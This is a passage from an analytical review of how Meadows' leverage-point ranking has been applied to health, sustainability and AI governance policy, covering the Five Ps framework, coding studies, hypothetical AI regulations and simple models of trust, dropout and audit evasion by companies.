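Several groups of researchers have sorted real policies by Meadows' levels. In *Systems change for the social determinants of health*, Carey and Crammond (2015) coded 168 recommendations from five major British and European reports on health inequality. They used both the full list and a five-level version that other researchers had developed for obesity policy. They coded 122 recommendations (73 per cent) as structural elements (ranks 12 to 10), 44 (26 per cent) as feedback loops, and 60 (36 per cent) as information, rules or self-organisation. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one recommendation could receive several codes. Few recommendations changed rules, and none fell at rank 4, the power to reorganise. The later reports relied less on numbers and more on trying to shift paradigms.

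Taheem, Woods-Townsend and colleagues (2022), in *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?*, looked for obesity plans from Southampton and 19 similar English local authorities and found plans for ten. Most of the actions in these plans fell under numbers, the weakest rank. Few acted on delays or on either kind of feedback loop, though two plans included actions at ten of the study's eleven levels. Taheem and colleagues left out transcending paradigms because they thought a council was unlikely to work on it. *Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (Riechers, Dorninger and colleagues, 2020), a review of food and energy research, found that interventions rarely address paradigms.

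Shallow measures are therefore common and very deep ones rare in all three bodies of work. The exact shares are less reliable because the categories are loose. Carey and Crammond use one recommendation, good early-years education for all with more for those in greater need, as an example of a paradigm change. They use it again, with some outreach added, as an example of a buffer, nine ranks lower. In the obesity study, a council's statement that its city "will be an active, healthy city" counts as an action on paradigms, although publishing that statement in a plan does not itself change anyone's beliefs. *The Public Health 12 framework*, a version of the list for health workers, gives a regional project to improve the taste of tap water as another example of action on paradigms.

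Some of those who assign policies to leverage points also think it is wrong to aim for a single rank per policy. *Leverage points to foster human–nature connectedness in cultural landscapes* describes small-scale farming as depending on land and fertiliser, but also on the goals and rules of the wider system. A policy can be given several codes to reflect this, but if it scores at both ends of the list, it is hard to tell which end produced its effect.

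Counting also gives every policy equal weight, a problem that better categories would not fix. A constitutional amendment and a small increase in a grant each count as one policy. If a government passed one major law and adjusted a hundred fees, its policies would look overwhelmingly shallow, even if the law had most of the effect.

### Whether deeper interventions work better

Taheem and colleagues conclude that public health officials should prioritize higher leverage points, especially when money is short. Their data cannot support this advice. Coding can show that most policies are shallow, but showing that deep interventions work better requires evidence of their results. Most policies may be shallow because officials lack imagination, or because shallow policies are cheaper, easier to pass and good enough.

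Carey and Crammond do report a few outcomes. Australia raised its tax on ready-mixed spirit drinks to reduce harmful drinking, particularly by young women. Consumption of other drinks rose, and alcohol-related violence did not change. This looks like the compensating feedback that system dynamics would predict for a change at rank 12, but the tax may have failed more because it was narrow than because of its rank. It applied to one product with many close substitutes, and a tax on all alcohol would have left drinkers with fewer. Researchers who reviewed the policy also thought they could not separate the tax's effect from those of the financial crisis, industry marketing and a national campaign against binge drinking.

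Carey and Crammond also draw on earlier research into "joined-up government", in which departments work together on a shared problem. More often than not, the system went back to how it had been before the reforms. They place these reforms mostly at rank 10, so the result is also consistent with Meadows' order. But they don't provide a similar record of how often attempts to change goals or paradigms succeed, which a comparison would need.

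More recent work has compared shallow and deep interventions directly. *Enhancing the transformative potential of sustainability innovations* reports that the most transformative innovations combined the two. Projects that tried to shift people's values and worldviews without concrete, easy measures had limited potential. The paper cites a similar finding for environmental projects in Colombia that drew on Indigenous values but changed little in practice. These findings count against reading the ranking as advice to aim only for the highest leverage points. But the paper judges innovations by their potential, and one with high potential may still achieve nothing.

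Some of the evidence may also be circular. *Leverage points for resilience*, a study of a food system in western Nepal, identifies eleven leverage points and links the deep ones to the capacity for transformation and the shallow ones to coping and adapting. This result is nearly true by definition, because researchers call a leverage point deep when changing it can transform a system. *Transformative potential of digital systems for promoting human-wildlife coexistence* uses Abson's four characteristics as a scale of "systemic depth" to measure sustainable transformation, so it cannot provide evidence that deeper interventions are more transformative.

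A real test of the ranking would compare interventions of similar cost that aim at the same outcome, with their ranks fixed in advance and failures included. A tax that achieves nothing still leaves a law and accounts behind, but a failed campaign to change a society's beliefs may leave almost no trace. A collection of famous paradigm changes will therefore include many powerful ones and few failures. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the deepest interventions are the hardest to measure, which makes this bias difficult to correct.

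### A ranking without a theory

Ryan Murphy, a researcher in systemic design, thinks the ranking lacks a theory as well as data. Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, observes that thousands of works have cited Meadows' article, yet her evidence for the order was her own experience and feedback from colleagues. In his view, the later frameworks, including Abson's, build on the list without criticising or validating it. He wants a theory of how leverage works in complex social systems, which could help predict when a lower-ranked intervention would work better than a higher-ranked one.

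Meadows' argument that lower places change to fit higher ones is part of such a theory, but it doesn't cover how to change a goal. Murphy complains that Meadows becomes almost spiritual just where practitioners most need instructions. Changes at lower places can also affect higher ones. An easy, visible success may change what people believe is possible, and a shallow measure would then be the way to bring about a deeper change.

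Murphy makes two further points that are hard to reconcile with a single ranking. He calls leverage fractal, meaning that a leverage point is often a smaller system with leverage points of its own. An analyst who wants to change a law can look for leverage in the committee that drafts it, and may find that the deciding factor is a deadline or a budget. Leverage also depends on who is using it. A policymaker can change a rule far more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may do better with a weaker leverage point within reach. Black and colleagues add that a deep point for one individual may be shallow for the surrounding economy. An intervention's rank therefore depends on which system the analyst chooses to study.

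Meadows' defenders can answer that she never offered the order as a law, which Murphy acknowledges. The introduction to a collection of sustainability research, *Leverage points for sustainability transformations*, likewise treats leverage points as a "lens" and draws nine guiding questions from the collection, on matters such as which system people are trying to change and whose interests count. Leverage points used this way only have to help people notice options they would otherwise have missed, so their order doesn't need to be correct.

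Carey and Crammond's study suggests that the ranking can prompt people to consider additional policies. After finding no recommendation at rank 4, they discuss a policy that would tie government funding for private schools to the performance of public ones, so that private schools lose money when public schools do badly. The policy arguably belongs with balancing loops at rank 8. They took it from existing research on adaptive policy, but the empty row in their table gave them a reason to bring it up.

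## Studies that sort AI interventions by leverage

The most developed adaptation of Meadows' list to AI is the Five Ps framework. Nabavi and Browne proposed it in a preprint, *Five Ps* (2022), and revised it in *Leverage zones in Responsible AI* (2023), published in the journal Humanities and Social Sciences Communications. The framework is for responsible AI, the effort to make AI systems fair, transparent and accountable, and to keep them within the law and society's expectations. They thought that people in this field tended to fix visible faults in software without asking what had caused them. They wanted a tool that would broaden people's view without requiring formal training in systems thinking.

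### The four leverage zones

The first P stands for the problem, which users of the framework have to locate before they choose a response. In the preprint, Nabavi and Browne give the example of an AI model that misclassifies things. A developer could treat this as a fault in the algorithm's parameters and adjust them, or question the assumptions behind the algorithm. The other four Ps are leverage zones, each a group of neighbouring leverage points treated as one level.

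| Zone | Meadows' ranks | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | 12 to 10 | Visible, adjustable features of an AI system | Tweaking an algorithm to reduce bias |
| Process | 9 to 7 | Feedback and delays in how people design, build and deploy AI | Bringing more diverse people into the development team |
| Pathway | 6 to 4 | Information flows, rules and the organisation of power | Giving consumers ownership of their data |
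| Purpose | 3 to 1 | Goals, values and worldviews | Giving up engagement as a platform's main aim |

The ranks in the table are inferred from Nabavi and Browne's descriptions of each zone and the planning questions they attach to it. For example, one of their questions under Process is how to reduce delays, so rank 9 (delays) belongs there. This grouping is the same as the one Abson and colleagues made for sustainability research, with new names.

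Nabavi and Browne say that problems in the Parameter zone take relatively little effort to fix. This is true of many settings in an algorithm, but the zone also includes buffers and physical structure (ranks 11 and 10), which are hard to change. For AI, these include stocks of chips and the factories that make them. Moving chip production to another country is enormously expensive for a government, even though it is an intervention in the lowest zone.

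### One company, four responses

Nabavi and Browne illustrate the differences between the zones with a social media company whose AI system causes misinformation and extremism. In the Parameter zone, its engineers adjust the algorithms to correct biases and improve content moderation. Over time, they may build software tools that make principles such as fairness and explainability measurable. Users may notice better moderation, but the company's business remains the same.

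Nabavi and Browne go further in the preprint, writing that if the business model is only concerned with maximising engagement, tweaking the algorithms will have "no direct impact" on the circulation of misinformation, because such models will keep rewarding inflammatory content. They are predicting that compensating feedback would cancel the entire effect, an offset share of 1. The mechanism is plausible, since when moderators remove a post, the system fills the space with the next most engaging one, which may be just as bad. But the offset would be complete only if the platform never ran short of equally engaging misinformation, and the preprint doesn't include any measurement of the offset. The journal version drops the prediction and keeps the milder argument that a for-profit company is unlikely to support changes that could reduce its revenue.

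In the Process zone, the company publishes professional guidelines, trains its staff and recruits a more diverse team, in the hope that people with different views will question one another's assumptions while there is still time to change the product. The preprint calls this first-order change, in which a company adapts its practices to new circumstances.

Second-order change, in the Pathway zone, alters the company's structure. The company sets up a review board, makes particular people responsible for checking products against its principles, and works with other organisations on shared guidelines. Nabavi and Browne doubt that voluntary arrangements are enough. In 2023, they wrote that no strong, unified regulation gave AI companies a duty to the public, so society could only hope that companies' own values or concern for their reputation would lead them to behave better. They also quote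 the AI ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's complaint that such partnerships had produced vague principles and few specific recommendations.

Finally, in the Purpose zone, the company replaces the aim of maximising engagement with something like truth-seeking or social cohesion. Nabavi and Browne point to Polis, an experimental platform that highlights diverse views and looks for consensus. Polis is evidence that a platform can have a different goal, but not that a large company that depends on engagement for revenue can adopt one and stay in business. Their argument about revenue applies most strongly here, because a company that rejects a change to its algorithm because it would cost money has even more reason to reject a change of purpose.

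The example also shows that the same code edit can belong to either the top or the bottom zone. A platform that wants consensus instead of engagement has to edit its ranking algorithm to change what it optimises. That edit belongs in the Purpose zone if the company's aims have changed, but in the Parameter zone if the company has merely found a better predictor of profit than engagement. An outsider who saw only the new code could not tell which had happened.

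### Is most responsible-AI work shallow?

In the preprint's abstract, Nabavi and Browne claim that "the majority of current initiatives" are low-order interventions such as short-term fixes and adjusted parameters. As examples, they cite research on explaining models and reducing bias, software tools from the major AI companies, and critics who describe corporate programmes as "ethics washing", meaning a show of ethical behaviour for selfish reasons. They selected these examples themselves rather than drawing a sample of initiatives, assigning each one to a zone and counting the results. The claim may well be right, and it resembles what researchers found when they coded British health policies.

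The journal version's abstract omits the claim, and Nabavi and Browne note in the article that the research generated no data. A trace of the claim remains in the body, where they write that the existing paradigm "mostly overlooks" structures, norms, values and goals.

A proper count would have been possible. According to the preprint, an OECD observatory was tracking more than 300 AI policy initiatives in January 2021. Researchers could have drawn a random sample of them, written a rule for each zone and had two people apply the rules independently. The result would depend heavily on the sample, though, because government initiatives probably include many rules and national strategies, which belong in the higher zones, while company programmes include more software. Nabavi and Browne list 15 tools for fairness, explainability and accountability as examples of company work. Their other examples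 include government principles, technical standards, certification schemes and university courses.

The coders would also need clearer definitions. Guidelines appear in the Process zone when a company publishes them for its professionals, but in the Pathway zone when a partnership develops them. Drawing up principles is a Process question, but quantifying them is a Parameter question. Model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs, are also hard to classify. Nabavi and Browne list them as accountability tools, which they put in the Parameter zone in their social-media example. But model cards also give outsiders information they did not have, which would place them in the Pathway zone. With enough cases like this, coders' choices could determine whether most initiatives count as shallow.

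### Rising leverage without a fixed hierarchy

Nabavi and Browne draw the Five Ps as a triangle, with leverage increasing from Parameter to Purpose along one axis and effort and reward along the other. They say the Purpose zone has the most potential to change a system, but in both versions they also say that the Five Ps are "not part of a fixed hierarchy of change".

One way to reconcile these statements is to read the axis as showing potential, which a particular intervention may not fulfil. Nabavi and Browne add that scale and reach affect how much a system's behaviour changes. On this reading, a small adjustment that every large platform makes could achieve more than a new mission at one minor company. That seems sensible, but Nabavi and Browne also want people to use the framework to judge the "relative strength" of interventions. If a large Parameter change can have more effect than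 a small Purpose change, people can't judge an intervention's strength from its zone alone.

Including effort improves on Meadows, whose ranking mostly leaves out the difficulty of making a change. But the effort axis has no scale, so it can't be used to choose between two measures. Suppose a Purpose change takes twenty times the effort of a Parameter change. The triangle doesn't show whether the Purpose change has ten times the effect, which would make the Parameter change twice as effective per unit of effort, or thirty times, which would make the Purpose change 1.5 times as effective.

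Nabavi and Browne acknowledge that no long-term experiments have shown that a policy turns out better, or even differently, when its designers consider Meadows' leverage points. They also think that no controlled experiment could account for every variable in a complex system. That is a good reason not to expect a randomised trial of a national AI law, but a smaller experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign planning teams to use either the Five Ps or an ordinary checklist, then have judges rate the plans without knowing which team used which. This would show whether the framework broadens people's thinking, but not whether the broader plans work.

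### Barriers in every zone

Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, a paper for a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, applied the Five Ps to the reasons why responsible AI so often fails in practice. Ruster, who is also at the Australian National University, identified four common barriers from existing research:

- **Perceived neutrality.** Developers regard their software as a neutral tool and feel no responsibility for how others use it.
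- **Power to act.** People see a problem but cannot do anything about it. In a 2023 study by Widder and colleagues, software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical concerns, but many did not act because they needed the income, feared being unable to find another job or depended on their employer for a visa.
- **Modularity.** Each team builds one component, nobody understands the whole system, and dealing with harm is always someone else's job.
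- **Organisational culture.** Checklists and principles achieve little in a company that does not value responsibility.

Ruster then divided existing practices into technical ones, such as software toolkits, checklists, impact assessments and audits, and sociotechnical ones, which also consider people and institutions. Ruster placed both kinds on the Five Ps along with the barriers and found a "profound mismatch", with barriers operating in all four zones but technical practices only in the Parameter and Process zones.

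The mapping is one researcher's reading of the literature. The paper describes no search procedure, no rules for assigning a practice to a zone and no second coder. Its main finding is also partly true by definition. Ruster defines a technical problem as one that people can solve with existing know-how and through an organisation's "current structures, procedures and ways of doing things". The Pathway zone consists largely of changes to those structures, so the definition excludes technical practices from most of that zone.

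The argument also assumes that only a response in the same zone as a barrier can overcome it. Suppose an engineer stays silent because losing the job would mean losing a visa. A longer grace period for visa holders who change jobs would only change a number, but it might help that engineer more than a new statement of corporate values. Meadows allows for this in her exception for numbers.

Ruster recommends six sociotechnical practices and lists the zones each one targets. Five target Purpose, five target Pathway, four target Process and none targets Parameter. Ruster wants these practices to accompany technical ones, so the gap at Parameter is not a flaw in the advice. Each practice targets at least two zones. "Located accountability" targets three because it combines several different actions: recording a component's known flaws for the next team, writing ethical requirements into contracts,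 and putting good relationships ahead of growth. When a practice targets three of the four zones, its zones do little to distinguish it from the alternatives.

Ruster's best evidence against relying on toolkits is a quoted 2021 assessment by Morley and colleagues that there was little evidence that any of the tools for turning principles into practice made algorithmic systems easier to govern. This evidence does not depend on the mapping. But the six alternatives have no established record of success either. Ruster also cites the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which the responses to a complex system must be at least as varied as the problems it produces. The law supports using many kinds of intervention, but it does not imply that the deeper ones are stronger.

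### Other ladders for technology

The Five Ps are not the only adaptation. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology, credits Meadows for its own list of six levers. It is about social-media platforms rather than AI as such, and it runs from the weakest lever to the strongest:

1. Platform changes, such as asking users to read an article before they share it.
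2. Internal governance changes, such as paying employees bonuses for users' well-being instead of engagement.
3. External regulation, such as privacy laws.
4. Business model changes, such as moving from advertising to subscriptions.
5. Economic goal changes, such as turning Facebook into a public benefit corporation, a company that answers to more than its shareholders.
6. Operating paradigm changes, such as the public coming to see viral social media as it now sees cigarettes.

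The Center for Humane Technology says that difficulty generally increases with leverage, and it recommends working on several levers at once. The order of its levers partly reflects who has to act. A platform that voluntarily limits a feature that is bad for children pulls the first lever, but a law requiring the same limit belongs to the third. Meadows' list has no such step from company to government, although a law may deserve a higher place because a company can't quietly reverse it. The two schemes for social media also rank review boards differently. The Center places its example, an oversight board for unsafe design features, second from the bottom, while Nabavi and Browne put review boards in the Pathway zone, one level from the top.

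*From Intelligence to Wisdom*, an essay on AI safety by s1m0n, who says AI did much of the writing, sorts interventions into parameters, feedback, design and intent. It counts limits on computing power and safety audits as parameters, and compares audits to a buffer because they catch problems before a model's release. It places transparency rules under feedback, new laws and institutions under design, and a shift from maximising profit to maximising well-being under intent. It also puts delays under parameters and information flows under feedback, each one level lower than in the Five Ps. A duty to disclose dangerous capabilities is therefore a middling intervention for s1m0n but a deep one for Nabavi and Browne, though both start from Meadows' twelve leverage points.

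In the essay, s1m0n argues that limits on computing power might fail because developers will find ways around them if competition rewards powerful AI, and concludes that safety work must also reach incentives and goals. s1m0n concedes that changes of intent are slow and difficult, and that quicker measures at lower levels may help prevent a catastrophe. Which kind of work deserves more money depends on how much time is left, and the four levels contain no estimate of that.

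### The phrase without the ranking

Other writers take the idea of a leverage point from Meadows but do not sort their proposals by leverage. Metagov, a community that works on collective self-government, divides AI into the layers of technology used to build it and suggests ways for ordinary people to gain some control over each layer, without implying that one has more leverage than another. *Collective Governance for AI*, the Living Library's extract from Metagov's document, credits Meadows for the phrase "points of intervention" and for the importance of feedback loops. Its examples of governance include voting for board members, submitting improvements to code, organising a union and holding a potluck dinner.

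*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) cites Meadows and defines leverage points much as she did. It proposes finding them by mapping the actors, incentives and feedback loops around a particular AI system. This is arguably closer to Meadows' practice as a modeller than her general ranking is, because the leverage depends on the system mapped.

*Decoding the Black Box* (2025) uses the phrase "leverage points" without most of its original meaning. It lists transparent data handling, the involvement of diverse groups and routine audits as leverage points for AI governance, without ranking them by strength. It recommends them because they promise improvement "without resorting to radical, disruptive measures". For Meadows, the strongest leverage points are the ones a system resists most, and changing them can be very disruptive. A count of papers that mention leverage points would include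 this one, although it has little to do with her argument.

Classifications that make no claim about leverage can still be useful because there is so much legislation to sort. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* sorts legislation by the harm it addresses, the factors that should guide its design and the actor it targets. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) sorts by type of policy instrument, such as taxes, bans, liability rules and oversight bodies, and counts both audits and disclosure requirements as information tools. These schemes are easier to apply consistently than Meadows' ranks because a coder only has to read the law, not predict how a system will respond to it. However, they don't show which laws are likely to achieve the most.

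### Five interventions on both scales

Five hypothetical measures can show how well Meadows' list and the Five Ps work for comparing AI policies:

- A compute threshold: developers must arrange outside testing of any model that they train with more than a set amount of computation.
- A chip export control: companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to a rival country.
- A mandatory audit: outside inspectors examine each developer every year, and a regulator can block unsafe models.
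- A disclosure duty: developers must publish reports of serious incidents.
- A change of company charter: a developer amends its founding document to put public safety above returns to shareholders.

The placements below are this report's own, not those of Meadows, Nabavi and Browne or any other source. They apply the published definitions to each measure in three ways: by its legal form, by what it changes directly, and by what it may lead to later.

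| Measure | By legal form | By direct change | By what it may set off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 5, rules (Pathway) | 12, the amount of computation at which a duty begins (Parameter) | 8, testing that catches unsafe models (Process) |
| Chip export control | 5, rules (Pathway) | 12, the flow of chips (Parameter) | 7, slower growth in computing power and revenue (Process) |
| Mandatory audit | 5, rules (Pathway) | 8, inspection and correction (Process) | 6, new information if inspectors publish their findings (Pathway) |
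| Disclosure duty | 5, rules (Pathway) | 6, information for outsiders (Pathway) | 8, pressure from customers and regulators (Process) |
| Change of charter | 5, rules (Pathway) | 3, the company's goal (Purpose) | 7, less reinvestment in ever larger training runs (Process) |

All five measures tie when ranked by legal form. A charter is a company's constitution, and the other four are laws or regulations. Ranking by direct change produces the order a reader of Meadows would expect, with the charter first, disclosure second, the audit third, and the threshold and export control last. In the last column, the audit ranks first, and disclosure and the threshold tie for last.

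Of the ten possible pairs among the five measures, four have the same order in the last two columns, three reverse, and three are tied in only one column. For example, disclosure ranks above the export control by direct change but below it by what it may set off. Using the four zones instead of twelve ranks removes that reversal, but only because every measure except the audit then ties in the last column. The audit still ranks below disclosure and the charter by direct change and above both by what it may set off.

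Disclosure falls in rank because of an oddity in Meadows' list, which places information flows above the balancing loops they can create. An analyst who credits a disclosure duty with creating such a loop therefore ranks it lower than one who considers only the information it provides.

The export control is hard to rank for a different reason, which is that its rank depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. In the exporting country, the control is a rule that reduces a flow. In the target country, it might prompt companies to reorganise their supply chains (rank 4) or strengthen the belief that AI is a race (rank 2). An analyst could cite these responses to place the control near the top of the list, although both would work against its purpose. The Five Ps help little here, because Nabavi and Browne designed them for people trying to improve an AI system, not for governments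 that want opposite things from the same supply of chips.

Even the charter's placement is uncertain, although it ranks first by direct change, because Meadows infers a goal from behaviour. If the developer amends its charter and goes on acting as before, its goal has not changed and the amendment does not belong at rank 3. An analyst who follows her definition therefore has to wait to see how the developer behaves before assigning the rank. That rules out a fair test, which needs the rank in advance. Other frameworks don't settle the matter. The Center for Humane Technology would treat a switch to a public benefit corporation as a change of economic goal, near the top of its list, whereas s1m0n counts safety-centred charters as design, below intent.

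These disagreements affect any estimate of what share of AI policy is shallow. In a hypothetical set of 40 software tools, 30 audits and 30 laws, 70 per cent of the initiatives are in the lower zones if audits count as Parameter or Process interventions, as they do for Ruster. The share falls to 40 per cent if audits belong in the Pathway zone because they give outsiders new information.

Comparing two versions of the same measure is more reliable. Suppose two states adopt identical audit laws, except that one keeps the inspectors' findings secret and the other publishes them. The second law adds an information flow and changes little else, so nobody has to decide whether an audit is a rule, a loop or a buffer. Meadows' ranking then leads to the falsifiable prediction that publishing the findings should improve developers' behaviour more than spending the same money on a slightly higher fine.

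## Formal and causal-loop models of AI governance

An audit can act as a balancing loop and still be too weak to stop bias from growing. *Decoding the Black Box* describes a biased AI model that reinforces its own bias, and periodic audits that correct it. Suppose each round of retraining increases the bias by 10 per cent and an audit then removes a fixed share of it. The bias still grows by 4.5 per cent a round if the audit removes 5 per cent (1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045), but shrinks by 1 per cent a round if it removes 10 per cent (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). The verbal description fits both cases, so distinguishing them requires numbers.

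*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) is another verbal account. It links finance to infrastructure, AI capability and productivity, and warns against adding governance at the end of this chain, when the technology's path would be hard to reverse. A simulation could examine this claim about delay by introducing the same rule earlier or later.

### Public trust and AI controversies

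Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, use equations to model how public trust in government AI and controversies about it affect each other. They ask whether trust recovers after a scandal or keeps moving away from its usual level.

In the model, a person's trust at the next step depends on the trust of the people around them, their own original trust and how much controversy they perceive. Controversy consists of a constant baseline plus a memory of past events, which fades. If everyone is identical, the model reduces to three equations, in which T is trust, S is perceived controversy and H is memory:

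- T(next) = aT + (1 − a)T₁ + bS
- H(next) = γH + αT + βS
- S = μ + H

Whether a shock dies out depends on the model's Jacobian, a grid of numbers showing how much a small change in each quantity now alters every quantity at the next step. Here its rows are (a, b) and (α, γ + β). The size of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue, called the spectral radius, is the factor that eventually multiplies the shock at each step. The shock dies out if this factor is below 1, as in the audit example.

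| Parameter | Meaning | Effect on stability |
|---|---|---|
| β | How strongly controversy breeds more controversy | Instability begins at about 0.50 if γ is 0.5 |
| γ | How slowly people forget | Instability begins at about 0.70 if β is 0.3 |
| α | How much trust raises later controversy | Slightly stabilising in the range tested, destabilising if very large |
| b | How much controversy lowers trust (a negative number) | Works together with α |
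| a and the social network | How much people influence one another, and who influences whom | Little effect if γ + β is well above a |
| μ and T₁ | Baseline controversy and original trust | None, although they change the usual levels of both |

The stability boundary is therefore close to γ + β = 1. With the paper's baseline values, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the spectral radius is about 0.9 and a disturbance halves in six or seven steps. If γ + β were 0.98, halving would take about 34 steps, and at 1.02 the disturbance would double about every 35 steps.

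This resembles Meadows' reason for ranking the gain of a reinforcing loop above ordinary numbers. Preventing some scandals would lower μ, while making one scandal less likely to lead to another would lower β. But in the model, the gain isn't always the better target. With α set to zero, halving μ from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the long-run level of controversy from 0.5 to 0.25, and lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 has the same effect. Lowering β also roughly halves the recovery time. The better measure depends on their costs and on how much a government values a quick recovery.

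Lai and colleagues conclude that a high-trust system can be fragile and a low-trust one stable. This is because their equations are linear, so the Jacobian is the same at every level of trust. If people reacted more strongly once trust fell below some point, stability would depend on the level of trust. They acknowledge that real trust probably has such tipping points, and present their conclusions as implications of the model, not empirical findings.

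Their assumption that α is never negative is more surprising. They reason that trust can come with greater attention to a system, and that people who expect automation to be nearly perfect react strongly when it fails. Controversy lowers trust, but under this assumption lower trust then reduces later controversy. The two therefore form a balancing loop, and collapse in their simulations comes from controversy generating more controversy. Someone could just as reasonably assume that distrustful people look for the next scandal, which would make α negative and the loop reinforcing. With a = 0.65, b = −0.03 and the baseline β and γ, the simplified model stays stable until α reaches about 14 if α is positive, but only until about −1.2 if it is negative.

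Data could show which assumption is closer to the truth, but Lai and colleagues have not calibrated the model. They simulated five people in the main experiments and ten in a comparison of social networks, with randomly drawn characteristics. In that comparison, an echo chamber widened the gap in trust between two groups from about 0.01 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 2, but barely moved the stability boundary.

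The equations also contain no regulator and nothing specific to AI, so an analyst has to decide which parameter a policy would change. Mandatory incident reports could raise β by drawing attention to more scandals or lower it by ending speculation. Stability also doesn't guarantee good governance because, according to the paper, controversy may die down when people have given up on getting redress.

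### From engineering students to AI regulation

*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) starts from a system with real data. At the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, Paz developed CAPIRE, a set of methods for studying why engineering students drop out. It treats dropout as a result of how students interact with the curriculum, university rules and events such as inflation and teachers' strikes.

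Paz first mapped the prerequisites between courses. The longest chain had fourteen courses and took at least seven semesters, so failing an early course could delay everything after it. A clustering algorithm then sorted students into five archetypes. For example, "early friction" students struggled in their first courses, while "late exhaustion" students progressed normally for several semesters before they fell behind. Tutoring was highly effective for the first group and had a negligible effect on the second.

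The simulation was an agent-based model, which follows many individual decision-makers instead of total stocks. Paz gave the simulated students characteristics from the university's data and decision rules calibrated to real behaviour, then varied the curriculum, the quality of teaching and the rules for keeping full enrolment rights. Better teaching and looser rules had modest effects on their own but substantially larger effects when the curriculum also had shorter chains. Some combinations lengthened the time to a degree without reducing dropout, leaving more students enrolled and struggling.

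The student records are observed data, while the effects of the combined policies come from the simulation, and neither concerns AI. For AI, Paz proposes a template called Complex Systems AI Governance, which would map the connections between AI systems, identify types of actors, specify how harms arise and simulate how companies would respond to a rule. The suggested types include large firms, start-ups and open-source communities, but they aren't derived from data as the student archetypes are. Paz says nobody has implemented the template yet.

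Paz justifies the transfer by arguing that universities and the AI industry share a structure, since both have feedback, adaptation, nonlinear effects and outcomes that depend on history. But cities and stock markets also have these properties, and a policy that works in one may not work in the other. Unlike a student, an AI company can also move to another country or lobby to change the rules. Paz acknowledges that AI companies have more power to resist and that data on them are scarcer. There is therefore a much stronger case for transferring the methods than the results.

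One of those methods gives a reason to fix a policy's rank before its results are known. Early versions of CAPIRE predicted dropout very well because they used information that became available only after the date of the prediction. When Paz removed that information, the predictions became less accurate but useful.

### Companies that adapt around rules

The claim that companies will work around AI rules is clearest in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, also by Paz. It describes a hypothetical regulator that requires bias audits and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that decide whom to hire. Companies respond by splitting one system into parts, including a filter, a recommendation tool and a human review, each of which falls below the legal threshold. Discrimination continues, but now arises from how the parts interact. Small companies that cannot afford such arrangements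 leave the market, which strengthens the large ones.

This could work even if auditors checked every stage. Suppose they object only when a stage accepts women at less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. If each of three stages accepts women at 90 per cent of men's rate, all three would pass the audit, but women would get through the whole process at only 73 per cent of men's rate.

This is Meadows' trap of rule beating. The example shows that splitting a system can defeat a rule, but not that companies do it. Paz writes that the pattern has appeared repeatedly but cites no case. For similar claims, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* cites other work by Paz and a 2021 legal article. The EU adopted its AI Act three years after that article, so the article can't show how companies responded to it.

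Paz recommends that regulators examine whole decision processes, monitor outcomes as well as paperwork, treat rules as provisional and simulate responses before a law takes effect. Examining the whole process would deal directly with the hiring example, because splitting the system would no longer help the company. Simulation is less certain to help, because it can reveal this evasion only if its designers have already thought of it and allowed simulated companies to split their systems. Its main use would be to estimate how many companies would find evasion worthwhile at different levels of cost and enforcement.

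*The Digital Gorilla* is more concerned with organisations that adapt to AI itself. They redesign procedures around a system and train staff to work with it, until removing it becomes very disruptive. The paper argues that regulation often arrives after this has happened, and proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, each checking the others' power. It also mentions industry warnings that compliance costs will drive AI development to countries with looser rules. These warnings are weak evidence of what companies will do, because a company that wants lighter regulation has reason to make them even if it doesn't plan to move.

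### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, also want rules that can change, but their reasons are uncertainty and timing, not evasion. They argue that by the time regulators understand an AI system's effects, it may be too late to intervene. They therefore recommend that regulators have the resources to act early and at scale, revise rules as conditions change, and sometimes act on incomplete evidence. For example, a regulator could tighten safety standards when interim tests find dangerous capabilities, without waiting for final results.

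Kolt and colleagues' argument for acting early depends on how harm grows. A harm that doubles every month is 64 times as large after six months, while one that grows each month by its initial amount is only seven times as large. Based on research into pandemics and power failures, they expect exponential growth when AI systems are closely connected to one another or to infrastructure. The case for acting early is much weaker for an isolated system with a limited fault. They tell regulators to consider these differences but leave thresholds for particular cases to future work.

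Speed also matters when revising rules. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a legislature that took two years to change a compute threshold would face training runs 16 to 25 times as large as when it began. Kolt and colleagues see advantages in broad standards that give regulators discretion, because detailed rules can't anticipate every case.

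Flexible rules can also become weaker. One of their examples is the 2023 US executive order on AI, which required companies to report information to the government. A president could change it without Congress, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act is harder to amend as a whole, but officials can update some of its provisions. The difficulty of amending the Act makes its basic protections harder to remove, but mistakes in them could also last longer.

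Early action may not last either. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game about AI development. Its designers assumed that companies race ahead unless governments intervene, so the racing is not a finding. But in some games, players chose to take strong action on AI safety early and later turned to other goals. Players in a game, however, don't face voters or companies whose money is at stake.

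### Models of AI races and chip controls

Most mathematical models of AI races come from game theory. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an early one by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), in which companies compete to develop transformative AI. A company can improve its chance of winning by cutting back on safety, but this encourages its rivals to do the same and makes disaster more likely after the race. The model is static, so it has no delays or stocks that build up.

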